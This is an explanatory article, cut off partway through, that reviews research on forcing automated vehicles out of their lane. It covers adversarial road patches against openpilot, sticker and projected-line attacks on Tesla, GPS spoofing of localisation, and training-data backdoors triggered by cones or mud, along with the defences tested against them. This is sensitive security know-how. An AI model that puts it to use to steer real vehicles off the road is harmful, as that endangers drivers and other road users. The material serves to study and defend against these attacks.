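# How attackers could force automated vehicles off the road: attack methods, defences and consequences

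## How a car keeps to its lane and what it takes to push it out

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades these vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5, and most research on steering attacks concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise work this way. The Level 2 function that keeps the car in the middle of its lane is called lane centring. At Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within set conditions, such as one mapped city, and needs no human. Robotaxis are the most familiar example.

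Both kinds of vehicle steer by an estimate of where the road is. Anyone who can corrupt that estimate, or the steering commands based on it, can push the vehicle sideways. Researchers measure the effect as lateral deviation, which is how far the vehicle has moved sideways from where it should be, usually the centre of its lane. Lane departure means that part of the vehicle crosses its lane line, while road departure means that the vehicle leaves the paved road, which takes a larger deviation wherever there is a shoulder. The difference matters because many attacks that researchers count as successes are lane departures.

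### Finding the road

A Level 2 car detects its lane again in every camera frame. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. Software crops the picture from a forward camera to the stretch of road ahead, and a neural network (a program that has learned its task from example images) marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve through each set of points. The car normally tries to follow a path midway between the two curves. Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so many networks also reuse part of their previous result to steady the output.

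Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, sort lane-detection networks into four families. The first classifies every pixel as line or background, which is accurate but slow; reverse engineers found this type in a Tesla Model S. The second picks one pixel per image row, the third starts with straight candidate lines and shifts them sideways, and the fourth fits a curve directly. Curve fitting needs little enough computing power to run on a device like a smartphone. openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system by comma.ai, uses this method and often appears in this research because anyone can inspect its code. All four families rely only on how the road surface looks. Sato and Chen point out that a car can stay centred even when the detected lines are well off, provided they run parallel to the real ones, but that mistaking the neighbouring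 lane's line for the car's own produces a large deviation.

Most driverless cars work differently, or did when *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) described the field. They steer by a detailed map prepared in advance. The map holds the position of every lane, so the software has to work out where the vehicle is on the map to within centimetres, which is called localisation. A satellite receiver with corrections from ground stations gives one position. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, gives another when software matches its scans against scans stored in the map. An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks movement between those fixes. Reflected signals can distort the satellite position, and rain, fog or an outdated map can impair the LiDAR match, so the software combines all three sources into one estimate, weighting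 each by its estimated reliability. This is called sensor fusion. Baidu's Apollo, a Chinese driverless system, reached an accuracy of 5.4 centimetres this way.

In the systems that Shen and colleagues examined, the perception software detected only obstacles, and the car relied on localisation alone to detect that it was leaving the road. If the position estimate is one metre too far left, the controller steers right until the estimate is at the lane centre, which leaves the real car one metre to the right of it. Obstacle detection does not prevent this, even when it works perfectly. A newer design, end-to-end driving, replaces much of the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering command.

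### One control cycle, and where an outsider can break in

openpilot's cycle, which Sato and colleagues document for the version of December 2019, is a convenient one to follow because every step is public. The camera supplies 20 frames a second. For each frame the network outputs the left line, the right line and its own prediction of a good driving path, each with a confidence score, and openpilot blends the three into one desired path. A planning method called model predictive control then searches for the steering angle that would follow this path best, given the present speed and steering angle. The actuation step turns the answer into small changes of angle and sends them out 100 times a second over the CAN bus, the shared network over which a car's internal computers exchange messages, including steering and braking commands. The wheels turn, the car moves, and the next frame shows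 the road from a slightly different place. A map-based car runs a similar loop, with the position estimate and the stored lane in place of the detected lines.

The actuation step limits steering changes to 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° between one camera frame and the next. If an attacker fools the network in a single frame, the planner may output a 90° turn, but the car will move sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h, according to Sato and colleagues. So an attack has to keep working over many frames in a row. The car turns during those frames, so each later frame shows the road from a position that depends on how well the attack worked in the earlier ones. Researchers therefore use closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors detect next, as in real driving. A pattern that fools a network on still photographs may have little effect on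 a moving car.

An outsider can enter this loop through the sensors, the internal network, or messages from other vehicles and the roadside. Sensors are the most exposed because they have to take in signals from outside the car. An attacker can alter the road surface that the camera films, or spoof a receiver or a LiDAR by sending it a false signal that it processes as real. An attacker with access to the CAN bus can bypass perception and planning and send steering commands. Some vehicles also use V2X, radio messages exchanged among vehicles and with roadside equipment, and a false hazard report can change the path that the planner chooses. As a rough rule, access closer to the wheels is harder to gain but leaves fewer of the car's own checks in the way.

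### Threat models

A success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker's knowledge varies most from study to study. A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, and so can calculate how each small change in the image would shift the detected lane and keep adjusting the image in whichever direction shifts it most. Sato and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, arguing that anyone can buy or rent the same model of car and reverse engineer it, and that openpilot's code is public. They also assume that the attacker has recordings of the target road, and that the victim drives at the speed limit with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead.

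A black-box attacker must infer how a system works by supplying inputs and observing outputs. Sato and Chen tested white-box and black-box versions of the same road-surface attack on four lane detectors, which gives some idea of how much inside knowledge helps. Without an attack, the detectors placed between 72% and 94% of lane points correctly. The white-box version cut this to between 36% and 58%, while the black-box version left it at 65% to 87%. These scores measure accuracy on images, which Sato and Chen show is a poor guide to whether a car stays in its lane. Shen and colleagues had to treat Apollo's fusion software as a black box because Baidu released it only in compiled form. Their attacker can control the position that the victim's satellite receiver computes and can track the victim's true position.

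The attacker's goal depends on the car's level of automation. A Level 2 car has a human supervisor, so Sato and colleagues set the goal of making the car leave its lane before the driver can take over. That favours a sudden swerve. A Level 4 car may have nobody at the wheel, and a slow drift can work as well or better, since fusion software tends to discard a position that changes abruptly but may accept one that shifts gradually.

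Making a car drift off the road is less certain to work when a driver is supervising it. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had drivers in a simulator supervise a car whose steering failed without any alert, at rates from barely noticeable to urgent. For every extra second before the car would have left the road, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react, which left them 0.36 seconds of extra safety margin. They therefore responded later to slower drifts but with more time to spare, and they left the road in only 0.25% of trials. However, they knew that failures were coming, and watching for them was their whole task. Drivers supervising a car on a real road have other things to think about. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers busy with something else responded more slowly to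 silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of lane more often. It rates such failures as at least as serious a risk as those the car announces.

### How far is far enough

The distances that studies use as the mark of success come from simple geometry. Take a lane of width W and a car of width C, driving in the exact centre. The gap on each side is

(W − C) / 2

and a car that moves sideways by this much touches the line. Sato and colleagues use a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, and US lane widths of 3.6 metres for a highway and 2.7 metres for a local road. Their thresholds are 0.735 metres and 0.285 metres. Both imply the same car: 3.6 − 2 × 0.735 gives 2.13 metres, and so does 2.7 − 2 × 0.285.

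For road departure, Shen and colleagues add the width of the shoulder, S, making the distance (W − C)/2 + S. Their car, a Lincoln MKZ, is 2.11 metres wide with its mirrors, by the same subtraction. Their figures imply shoulders of 0.6 metres on a local road and 1.2 metres on a highway. They also consider a wrong-way goal, in which the car must move sideways by W/2 + C/2 to be wholly inside the neighbouring lane.

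| Event, starting from the lane centre | Local road | Highway | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car touches the lane line (RAV4) | 0.285 m | 0.735 m | Sato and colleagues |
| Car touches the lane line (MKZ) | 0.295 m | 0.745 m | Shen and colleagues |
| Car's side reaches the outer edge of the shoulder | 0.895 m | 1.945 m | Shen and colleagues |
| Car is wholly in the next lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m | Shen and colleagues |

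Several of these choices make the attacker's job look easier than it would often be. *Lane Width*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives a design range of 2.7 to 3.6 metres for lanes on local roads, so the 0.285-metre figure applies only to the narrowest standard lane. In the widest local lane, the car would have to move as far as on a highway. The shoulder widths used here are also minimums. FHWA's *Shoulder Width* gives 1.2 to 3.6 metres for freeways, and with a 3.6-metre shoulder the MKZ would have to move more than 4.3 metres before it began to leave the pavement. The car's width also includes its mirrors, so a mirror crosses the line before the tyres do.

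Human drivers do not keep to the exact centre of the lane, and neither do the cars in the recorded drives that researchers use for these tests. Sato and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the car's path with the attack and its path without it. When researchers apply a threshold to that distance, a deviation of 0.735 metres may leave one car short of the line and put another well over it.

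### How long it takes

Sato and colleagues simulate the car with the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. If the front wheel points δ degrees away from straight ahead, and the distance between the axles (the wheelbase) is L, the car follows a circle of radius L / tan(δ). Anything that moves round a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v² divided by the radius, so the sideways acceleration is

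a = v² tan(δ) / L

The sideways acceleration from a given steering angle grows with the square of speed, so small steering errors matter a lot on a highway. The figures here assume a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering wheel that turns 16 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, both ordinary values for a car of this size. At 29 metres per second (65 mph), a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² then needs less than 0.2° at the road wheels, or about 3° at the steering wheel. Under the same assumptions, the single fooled frame described earlier moves the car sideways by about a quarter of a millimetre, which agrees with the published limit of 0.3 millimetres.

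A car that starts with no sideways speed and holds a constant sideways acceleration covers a distance d = ½at². Turned round, this gives the time:

t = √(2d / a)

A car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² reaches the highway threshold of 0.735 metres in about 1.2 seconds, and at 3 m/s² it takes about 0.7. The higher value is a reasonable maximum for a system that follows the rules, because UN Regulation 79 limits the sideways acceleration such systems may apply to 3 m/s² (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*). The last column below gives the acceleration at which the car reaches the threshold in exactly 2.5 seconds, the usual allowance for a driver's reaction.

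| Distance | Time at 1 m/s² | Time at 3 m/s² | Acceleration that takes 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 m (line, local road) | 0.75 s | 0.44 s | 0.09 m/s² |
| 0.735 m (line, highway) | 1.21 s | 0.70 s | 0.24 m/s² |
| 0.895 m (pavement edge, local road) | 1.34 s | 0.77 s | 0.29 m/s² |
| 1.945 m (pavement edge, highway) | 1.97 s | 1.14 s | 0.62 m/s² |

These times are somewhat too short, because steering takes time to reach its final angle. Under openpilot's cap, the same assumed car at 29 metres per second takes about 0.35 seconds to build up to 3 m/s², and it touches the highway line after roughly 0.87 seconds instead of 0.70. In Sato and colleagues' highway simulation at that speed, the road-patch attack took 0.97 seconds, so the simple formula is evidently good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

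This estimate also overstates the time the driver has to react. When the driver begins to counter-steer, the car is already moving sideways, and it keeps moving towards the line until the counter-steering stops it. If the driver steers back exactly as hard as the car steered out, stopping takes as much distance as the car has already covered. To avoid touching the line, the driver must therefore begin to counter-steer by the halfway point, which the car reaches after √(d/a). For the highway line, that is 0.86 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² and 0.49 seconds at 3 m/s². Steering back harder lets the driver start later, but risks overshooting the other way.

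### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

Sato and colleagues require their attack to succeed within 2.5 seconds, which they call the average driver reaction time to a road hazard. They take this figure from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. *Controlling Speed*, part of Georgia DDS's manual for commercial drivers, gives the same numbers as averages for an alert driver. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest official figure they found to avoid overstating their attack's effectiveness.

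As an average, though, 2.5 seconds is almost certainly too long. *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the road design manual of the American association of state highway officials (AASHTO), adopts 2.5 seconds as the reaction time for braking because it is longer than average. It was enough for about 90% of drivers in one of the underlying studies. According to Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety*, Johansson and Rumar timed 321 drivers who expected to brake and found a mean of 0.66 seconds, with about a tenth of drivers taking 1.5 seconds or more. Surprise added roughly one second, and adding that to the 1.5 seconds gives the 2.5 seconds used in the standard.

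Other sources agree that a typical alert driver reacts faster than the 2.5 seconds the attack researchers call "average". *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which pools four braking studies, reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds for an unexpected object. The California Highway Patrol teaches its officers a total of 1.5 seconds, while the state's handbook for commercial drivers gives 2.5. German road standards use 2.0 seconds, according to Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023). The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) puts most measured values between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, so the attack researchers' figure is at the top of that range.

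Nearly all of these figures describe people who are driving the car themselves and need to brake. Sato and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds, because someone supervising a Level 2 car is as passive about steering as an ordinary driver is about braking, and that real supervisors are probably slower still. The second claim has decent support. Paula and colleagues measured steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds among undistracted drivers in a simulated Level 2 failure, compared with an expected 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for surprised drivers with manual control. Part of the difference was the time drivers took to get their hands back to the wheel. Across takeover studies, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) finds mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*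 (2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers.

Many takeover experiments start timing when the car issues a takeover request. A car under attack may never issue one, and even in ordinary failures the request can come very late. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles gave warnings only about half a second before they left the lane.

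The choice of a 2.5-second deadline matters a great deal when the car steers gently, but hardly at all when it steers hard. At 3 m/s², the car touches the highway line in under a second on any of the estimates above, and even the quickest of Paula and colleagues' drivers needed 1.18 seconds to react. An attack that produces only 0.24 m/s² meets the deadline on a highway, but the car would have moved about 27 centimetres after 1.5 seconds, and a driver who reacted then could easily bring it back.

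Whether a driver can recover in time also depends on whether the boundary is the lane line or the edge of the pavement. On a highway with the 1.2-metre shoulder, if a driver reacts 1.2 seconds after a sideways acceleration error of 1 m/s² begins, the car is just short of the line and moving sideways at 1.2 metres per second. It will cross the line, but a correction of about 0.6 m/s² is enough to stop it before the pavement ends. With an error of 3 m/s², the car would be at about the pavement edge by the time the same driver reacted. An attentive driver therefore often cannot prevent the lane departure that studies count as success, but can sometimes still keep the car on the road.

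These calculations do not make a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel any safer. Shen and colleagues allow their attack two minutes, and only the car's own self-check can stop it sooner.

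## Road markings, patches and projected lines that mislead lane detection

In 2019, security researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put a few small stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed them into the oncoming lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* gives a short explanation: Autopilot took the stickers for lane markings and steered by them. (The lab also steered a Tesla with a gamepad after breaking into its Autopilot computer, but that attack bypassed lane detection.)

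Tesla called the sticker result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes, and should be ready to. Level 2 systems are designed to rely on the driver in this way, but the driver may react too late if the car swerves sharply.

A more basic limitation of the sticker test, as Sato and colleagues point out, is that Keen Lab ran it on a stretch of road without lane lines, while lane centring is meant for roads that have them. To find out how much this mattered, they simulated solid white lines drawn on marked roads and searched for the line that deflected openpilot most. The best line pushed the car out of its lane in 54% of cases with the largest drawing area they allowed, but in only 2.5% with the smallest, which was still longer than the stretch Keen Lab's stickers covered. A few stickers on a well-marked road would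 therefore probably have had little effect on openpilot, though Tesla's software may have been more or less sensitive.

### A pattern computed for a moving car

Sato and colleagues designed an attack to work on marked roads and finish before an attentive driver can react. It uses an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a neural network misread a scene. To a driver, the patch looks like a dirty road repair, with the real lane lines still in place, but openpilot's network detects a lane that bends to one side.

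Because of openpilot's steering limit, a single misread frame moves the car by no more than about 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. If the error persists, though, the distance grows quickly, because each fooled frame adds steering to what the earlier frames left behind. Suppose that one frame moves the car sideways by d, and that every later frame adds the same amount of steering again. After n frames the car has moved

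d × n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 6

If d is a quarter of a millimetre, the car moves about 10 centimetres in ten frames, or half a second. After fifteen frames it has moved about 31 centimetres, enough to touch the line on a narrow local road.

The hard part is misleading the network for that long, because the camera's view changes as the car turns. The attacker has to compute the pattern for views the camera will have only if the attack succeeds in turning the car.

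Sato and colleagues tested drafts of the pattern in simulation, because the computation takes thousands of rounds and they could not drive a real car past every draft. They started from an ordinary recording of the road. For each frame, they calculated where openpilot's last steering decision would have put the car, warped the recorded picture to show the road from there, and fed the result back to openpilot, whose next decision moved the simulated car again. The warping leaves gaps at the edges of the picture, but openpilot crops those away before it looks for lanes. They then adjusted the pattern to work over the whole sequence of frames.

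They ran the attack on 40 ten-second recordings of people driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car left and right in each recording, for a total of 80 scenarios, and tested three versions of the patch, from faint to conspicuous. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane-line threshold for the type of road. The faintest patch succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%) and took 0.903 seconds on average when it worked. The other two succeeded in all 80, in just under 0.89 seconds on average. Because of the steering limit alone, a car at 45 mph would need roughly three quarters of a second to reach the local-road threshold, so the patch must have misled the network in most of the frames.

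Much of this success came from modelling the car's motion. For comparison, Sato and colleagues computed patterns for a single frame while varying the position and angle of the view, a common way to make such patterns robust. With the largest patch, these patterns succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 100% for the full method. With the smallest patch, they never succeeded, while the full method still succeeded in 66% of cases.

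The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the car's actual position differed from the attacker's prediction by a metre on average, and at least 88% of the time when the car started close to either edge of its lane.

Changing the network made more difference. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of openpilot's lane detector with different internal designs, and achieved success rates of at least 90% on all of them when they computed a new pattern for each. A pattern made for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average. A software update that replaces the network would therefore make an existing patch less effective, but would not reliably stop it.

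### Crash tests in simulation and with a real car

Sato and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether the attack would make openpilot crash as well as leave its lane. On a highway, the car drove at 65 mph beside a concrete barrier, and on a local road it drove at 45 mph towards a truck in the opposite lane. They repeated the runs from 18 starting positions, and the car hit the barrier or the truck every time. The local-road attack took 1.36 seconds, somewhat longer than the highway one. Without the patch, the car strayed by no more than about 2 centimetres on average.

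The car had moved only about 0.76 metres sideways when it hit the barrier, so the barrier must have stood almost at the lane line. These simulations are evidence that leaving the lane can be enough to cause a serious collision where there is no shoulder, but not that the patch can steer a car across a wide shoulder and off the road.

A digital pattern also has to work once it is printed and filmed. The researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's own camera at them from a fixed position. With the patch, openpilot output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the researchers had calculated. Without it, the output was 0.9° to the right. Under 12 lighting conditions, from as dim as sunset to as bright as an overcast midday, the patch still produced steering angles between 20° and 25° to the left.

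The last experiment used a real Toyota Camry at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage on that car. Sato and colleagues altered openpilot to replace the lane detector's live output with false output recorded during a simulated attack, rather than placing a patch on the road. The ten trials therefore tested what a real car does once an attack has fooled its lane detector, but not whether a printed patch would have fooled it on that road.

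They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The Camry hit them in all ten trials, five times with its front and five times with its side, and touched none of them in ten trials without the attack. The car's other assistance features did little to help:

- Lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detector that the attack had corrupted.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
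- The researchers did not observe automatic emergency braking in any trial, although it was switched on. They suspect that Toyota's system brakes only when it calculates that a collision is extremely likely.

Cardboard is a weak target for radar, which may partly explain why the car did not brake. But the warnings suggest that the car detected the boxes in at least half of the trials.

A driver might notice the patch before it takes effect. To test this, Sato and colleagues showed 100 online participants pictures of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over from the lane-centring system. One second before the car would have left its lane, fewer than a quarter said yes, even for the most conspicuous patch. At 2.5 seconds, under 15% said yes for the two fainter patches, about as many as for a clean road repair. In *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper on the same experiments, Sato, Shen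 and colleagues concede that the participants may not represent ordinary drivers. They had accepted only people who would keep using the system on a normal road. The pictures also couldn't convey the feeling of a car starting to swerve, so the survey measures suspicion of the patch, not the ability to recover.

Sato and colleagues used recorded drives to test whether the pattern could mislead a moving car, the miniature road to test whether it still worked when printed, and the Camry to test the consequences. They acknowledge that they never drove a full-size car over a printed patch, for reasons of safety and access to a test track. Openpilot was also the only production system they tested, so the high success rates do not show that Tesla's or GM's systems are equally vulnerable.

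### Four lane detectors under the same attacks

Later in 2021, Sato and Chen connected four research lane detectors, one from each main design family, to openpilot's steering software. They used 20 recorded highway drives and tested attacks to the left and to the right on each. The table gives the share of attacks in which the car moved at least 0.735 metres in the attacker's intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The first column of figures gives the share of drives without an attack in which the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path.

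| How the detector finds lanes | No attack | Patch, white-box | Patch, black-box | Drawn line, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies every pixel (SCNN) | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Picks one pixel per row (UltraFast) | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Shifts straight candidate lines (LaneATT) | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Fits a curve directly (PolyLaneNet) | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

Curve fitting did best in every column, although it had been the least accurate of the four on still images without an attack. LaneATT had been the most accurate and was the easiest to mislead with a drawn line, so accuracy scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector here. The usual score counts a lane point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. A detected lane that is parallel to the real one but displaced can fail this test even though it is harmless, while one that bends enough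 to steer the car out of its lane can pass for most of its length.

The table does not justify recommending curve fitting, however. Sato and Chen note that PolyLaneNet is biased towards straight lines, which helps on highways but would help less on a winding road. Its low scores also seem partly due to a weak search for attacks. When they counted deviations in either direction, drawn lines computed against PolyLaneNet succeeded 48% of the time, but lines computed against LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet 90% of the time, so effective lines existed that the search had failed to find. openpilot's detector also fits curves, and the original patch defeated it almost every time.

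The no-attack column is another reason for caution, because a system that strays in a fifth or more of ordinary highway drives is far from ready to sell. The detectors strayed partly because they had been trained on a different set of road images, and partly because the simulation did not always match how people had driven. With only 40 attack scenarios per detector, the difference between 75% and 78% is a single scenario.

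### What defends against patches and drawn lines

The simplest defences alter the camera image before the network processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Sato and colleagues tested five on openpilot: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added random noise, blurring, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it). All five could weaken the attack at strong enough settings, but openpilot then began to leave its lane on ordinary roads too. At settings where openpilot still drove normally in every scenario, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The researchers suggest that these filters suit noise too faint for people to see, whereas the patch consists of coarse, visible stains.

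Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, had more success by changing how openpilot handles uncertain lane detections. They noticed that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply as the car approaches the patch. openpilot already responds to lower confidence by giving more weight to its own prediction of a good path, but this works badly here because the patch bends that prediction too.

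Their version switches to a second network when confidence falls below a threshold. For each point on a lane line, this network gives a position and an estimate of the noise in the image. It also runs several times with some of its internal connections randomly switched off. If the answers differ widely, the scene is probably unlike anything in its training. Jiao and colleagues add the two sources of uncertainty as variances:

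σ²(total) = σ²(data) + σ²(model)

They shift each detected line inwards by its total uncertainty, which leaves a narrower lane that often closes some way ahead. The planner gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty and computes a cautious path. With c as openpilot's overall confidence, the car then follows

c × (openpilot's path) + (1 − c) × (cautious path)

The system also slows the car, restricts its steering, and can fall back on the most confident result from the past 0.35 seconds. On recorded drives and in a simulator, the combination reduced lateral deviation by 55% to 90% compared with unmodified openpilot. If an attack would have moved the car one metre, the car would still move 10 to 45 centimetres. Neither distance would take it over the lane line on a highway, but 45 centimetres would take it well over the line on a narrow local road.

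The defence should have only a moderate effect on normal driving, because the car still uses the original network while confidence is high. However, worn markings or glare could also lower confidence and make the car slow down when there is no attack. A more serious concern is that the defence starts only when confidence drops, so an attacker who knew this would look for a pattern that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high.

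*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) did test its defence against attackers who adapt to it. The defence checks whether each lane is real after the detector has run, so it can work with any detector. It caught most fake lanes and very rarely rejected a real one, which is the error that matters most on the road. It performed slightly worse when the attacker took the check into account. These results only measure how well the defence identifies fake lanes, and a car also needs a safe way to respond once it has rejected the only lane it can find.

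Keeping the network secret helps somewhat. In Sato and Chen's results, the patch lost 23 to 35 percentage points when the attacker could not inspect the detector. They suspect that the black-box search works poorly when the patch must look like dirt, in which case a better search could recover some of the loss. Secrecy helped much less against drawn lines, which reached 90% on one detector without any inside knowledge.

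A car could also compare the detected lane with an independent source, such as a detailed map or a LiDAR that distinguishes paint from asphalt by how each reflects light. Sato and colleagues consider maps more practical for Level 2 cars, but they did not test a map-based defence. Because the car's estimate of its position on the map is never exact and lane detectors make mistakes, the two would sometimes disagree without an attack, and raising an alarm each time would soon annoy the driver.

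### Projected lines

Attackers can project false markings onto the road. *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 paper by Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, tested projected images, or "phantoms", on a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device. The systems treated projected people and road signs as real, and projected lane lines led the Tesla towards oncoming traffic. Security Affairs reports that the published demonstration shows the car crossing the yellow line in the middle of the road. Such an incident would be difficult to investigate because the attacker leaves nothing behind on the road.

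*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, which Ben-Gurion University reprinted from Ars Technica, explains that a person held the projector during the Tesla tests because of local drone laws. The paper, however, describes projection from a drone, and Sato and Chen later summarised the Tesla result as a drone attack at night. The article casts doubt on how alarming the result is. When Autopilot began to follow the false lines, the driver braked and took over, as Tesla tells drivers to do. The article also cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. The driver in the demonstration knew that something was about to happen, so it is weak evidence of how unsuspecting drivers would react.

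Nassi and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the car's existing camera to tell phantoms from real objects. It reached an AUC of 0.99, which means it rates a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object 99% of the time. AUC does not give the number of false alarms per hour of driving, which depends on the threshold a manufacturer chooses and on how rare phantoms are. Lane lines may also be harder to judge than people or signs, because a projected line is no flatter than a painted one, while a projected pedestrian is flatter than a real one.

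### Lane detectors poisoned in training

All of these attacks mislead a network that works as its developers intended. An attacker who can tamper with the training images can plant a fault, called a backdoor, in the network itself. Some of the images contain a chosen object, the trigger, together with false lane positions, and the network learns to associate the two. It works normally until the trigger appears on a real road.

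In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used triggers that look ordinary on a road, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud, and altered a tenth of the training images. Their backdoors made the detected lanes shift sideways, rotate or disappear. Across four detectors, the average success rate was between 67% and 76% on a set of mostly urban images and between 81% and 95% on highway images.

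Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the fault. On the urban images without a trigger, LaneATT's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.2%, and the largest drop among the four detectors was about three percentage points. A developer with no clean version for comparison would see nothing unusual in such figures.

Liao and colleagues also took 100 photographs of real cones in four places on closed roads, by day and by night, and ran a poisoned LaneATT on them. The attack that shifts lanes sideways succeeded 57% of the time, falling to between 45% and 49% with simulated rain, blur or partial obstruction. No car used these results to steer. The success rate for shifted lanes is again based on points within 20 pixels of a target position, a kind of measure that predicted driving poorly in Sato and Chen's tests. A moving car passes a cone quickly, and the false shift would have to persist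 from frame to frame to move the car far. The 57% is therefore reasonable evidence that real objects can trigger a backdoor, but it gives little indication of how often a car would leave its lane.

The defences that Liao and colleagues tried were disappointing:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Further training on clean images | 63.7% | not given |
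| Removing 50 of 512 units in the last layer | 73.7% | not given |
| Removing 400 of 512 units | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Removing most of the last layer suppresses the backdoor but ruins the detector. Liao and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which can describe pictures and answer questions about them, to look for anything odd in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 3% of those with mud and 6% of those with cones, which is not surprising since cones are a normal sight beside a road.

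Preventing the poisoning looks more promising than repairing the network afterwards. The attacker in this study has access to the training data and knows which detector the victim will use. A cone on the road can trigger the attack only if the network has already been poisoned. A manufacturer that collects its own images and controls who can change the labels is therefore a much harder target than one that trains on outside data.

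### Newer tests

Much of the recent research on these attacks has moved away from production cars. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, citing earlier work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still fail to affect the complete driving system. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) focuses on lane perception. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attacks on software that builds a map as the car drives.

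The later studies do not repeat the older attacks on the systems people use today. Keen Lab's stickers and Nassi's projected lines worked on Teslas from 2019 and 2020, whose software Tesla has since replaced many times. The road patch worked on openpilot versions from 2019 or earlier. The later studies also do not test a printed patch under a moving, full-size car, which Sato and colleagues had to leave out. The old success rates may not apply to end-to-end driving networks, because these may not detect lane lines as a separate step.

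## Attacks on driving networks that map the road or choose the path

Newer driving systems use neural networks for more tasks than lane centring does, and researchers have attacked several designs. Some networks map the road around the car as it drives. End-to-end networks output the car's path. Other systems include a vision-language model that reads signs and helps decide what the car should do next.

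Networks that map the road or choose the path can fail in more ways than a lane detector. A wrong map may omit a side road, and a wrong decision may send the car left at a junction or forward when it should stop. Many published attack success rates count such errors, but only some of these errors would take the car off the road.

### Maps drawn while driving

The detailed maps that most driverless cars rely on are expensive to make and soon go out of date. Online map construction avoids this cost. Cameras all round the car feed a network, which outputs the road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as lines seen from above, and the planner searches for a path between those lines. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study by Yang Lou and colleagues, companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Baidu Maps have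 adopted the technique.

Lou and colleagues found that these networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical. They took 100 scenes in which the left and right road edges had similar shapes, as on straight roads, and 100 in which one edge turned away, as at forks and merges. With no attack, a network called MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetrical scenes as symmetrical, and an older one called VectorMapNet drew 60. (One sentence in the paper gives 35 for MapTR, but only 31 adds up to 100 with the other counts.) MapTR also drew 19 of the symmetrical scenes as asymmetrical, so its bias is modest. VectorMapNet did so in only 7.

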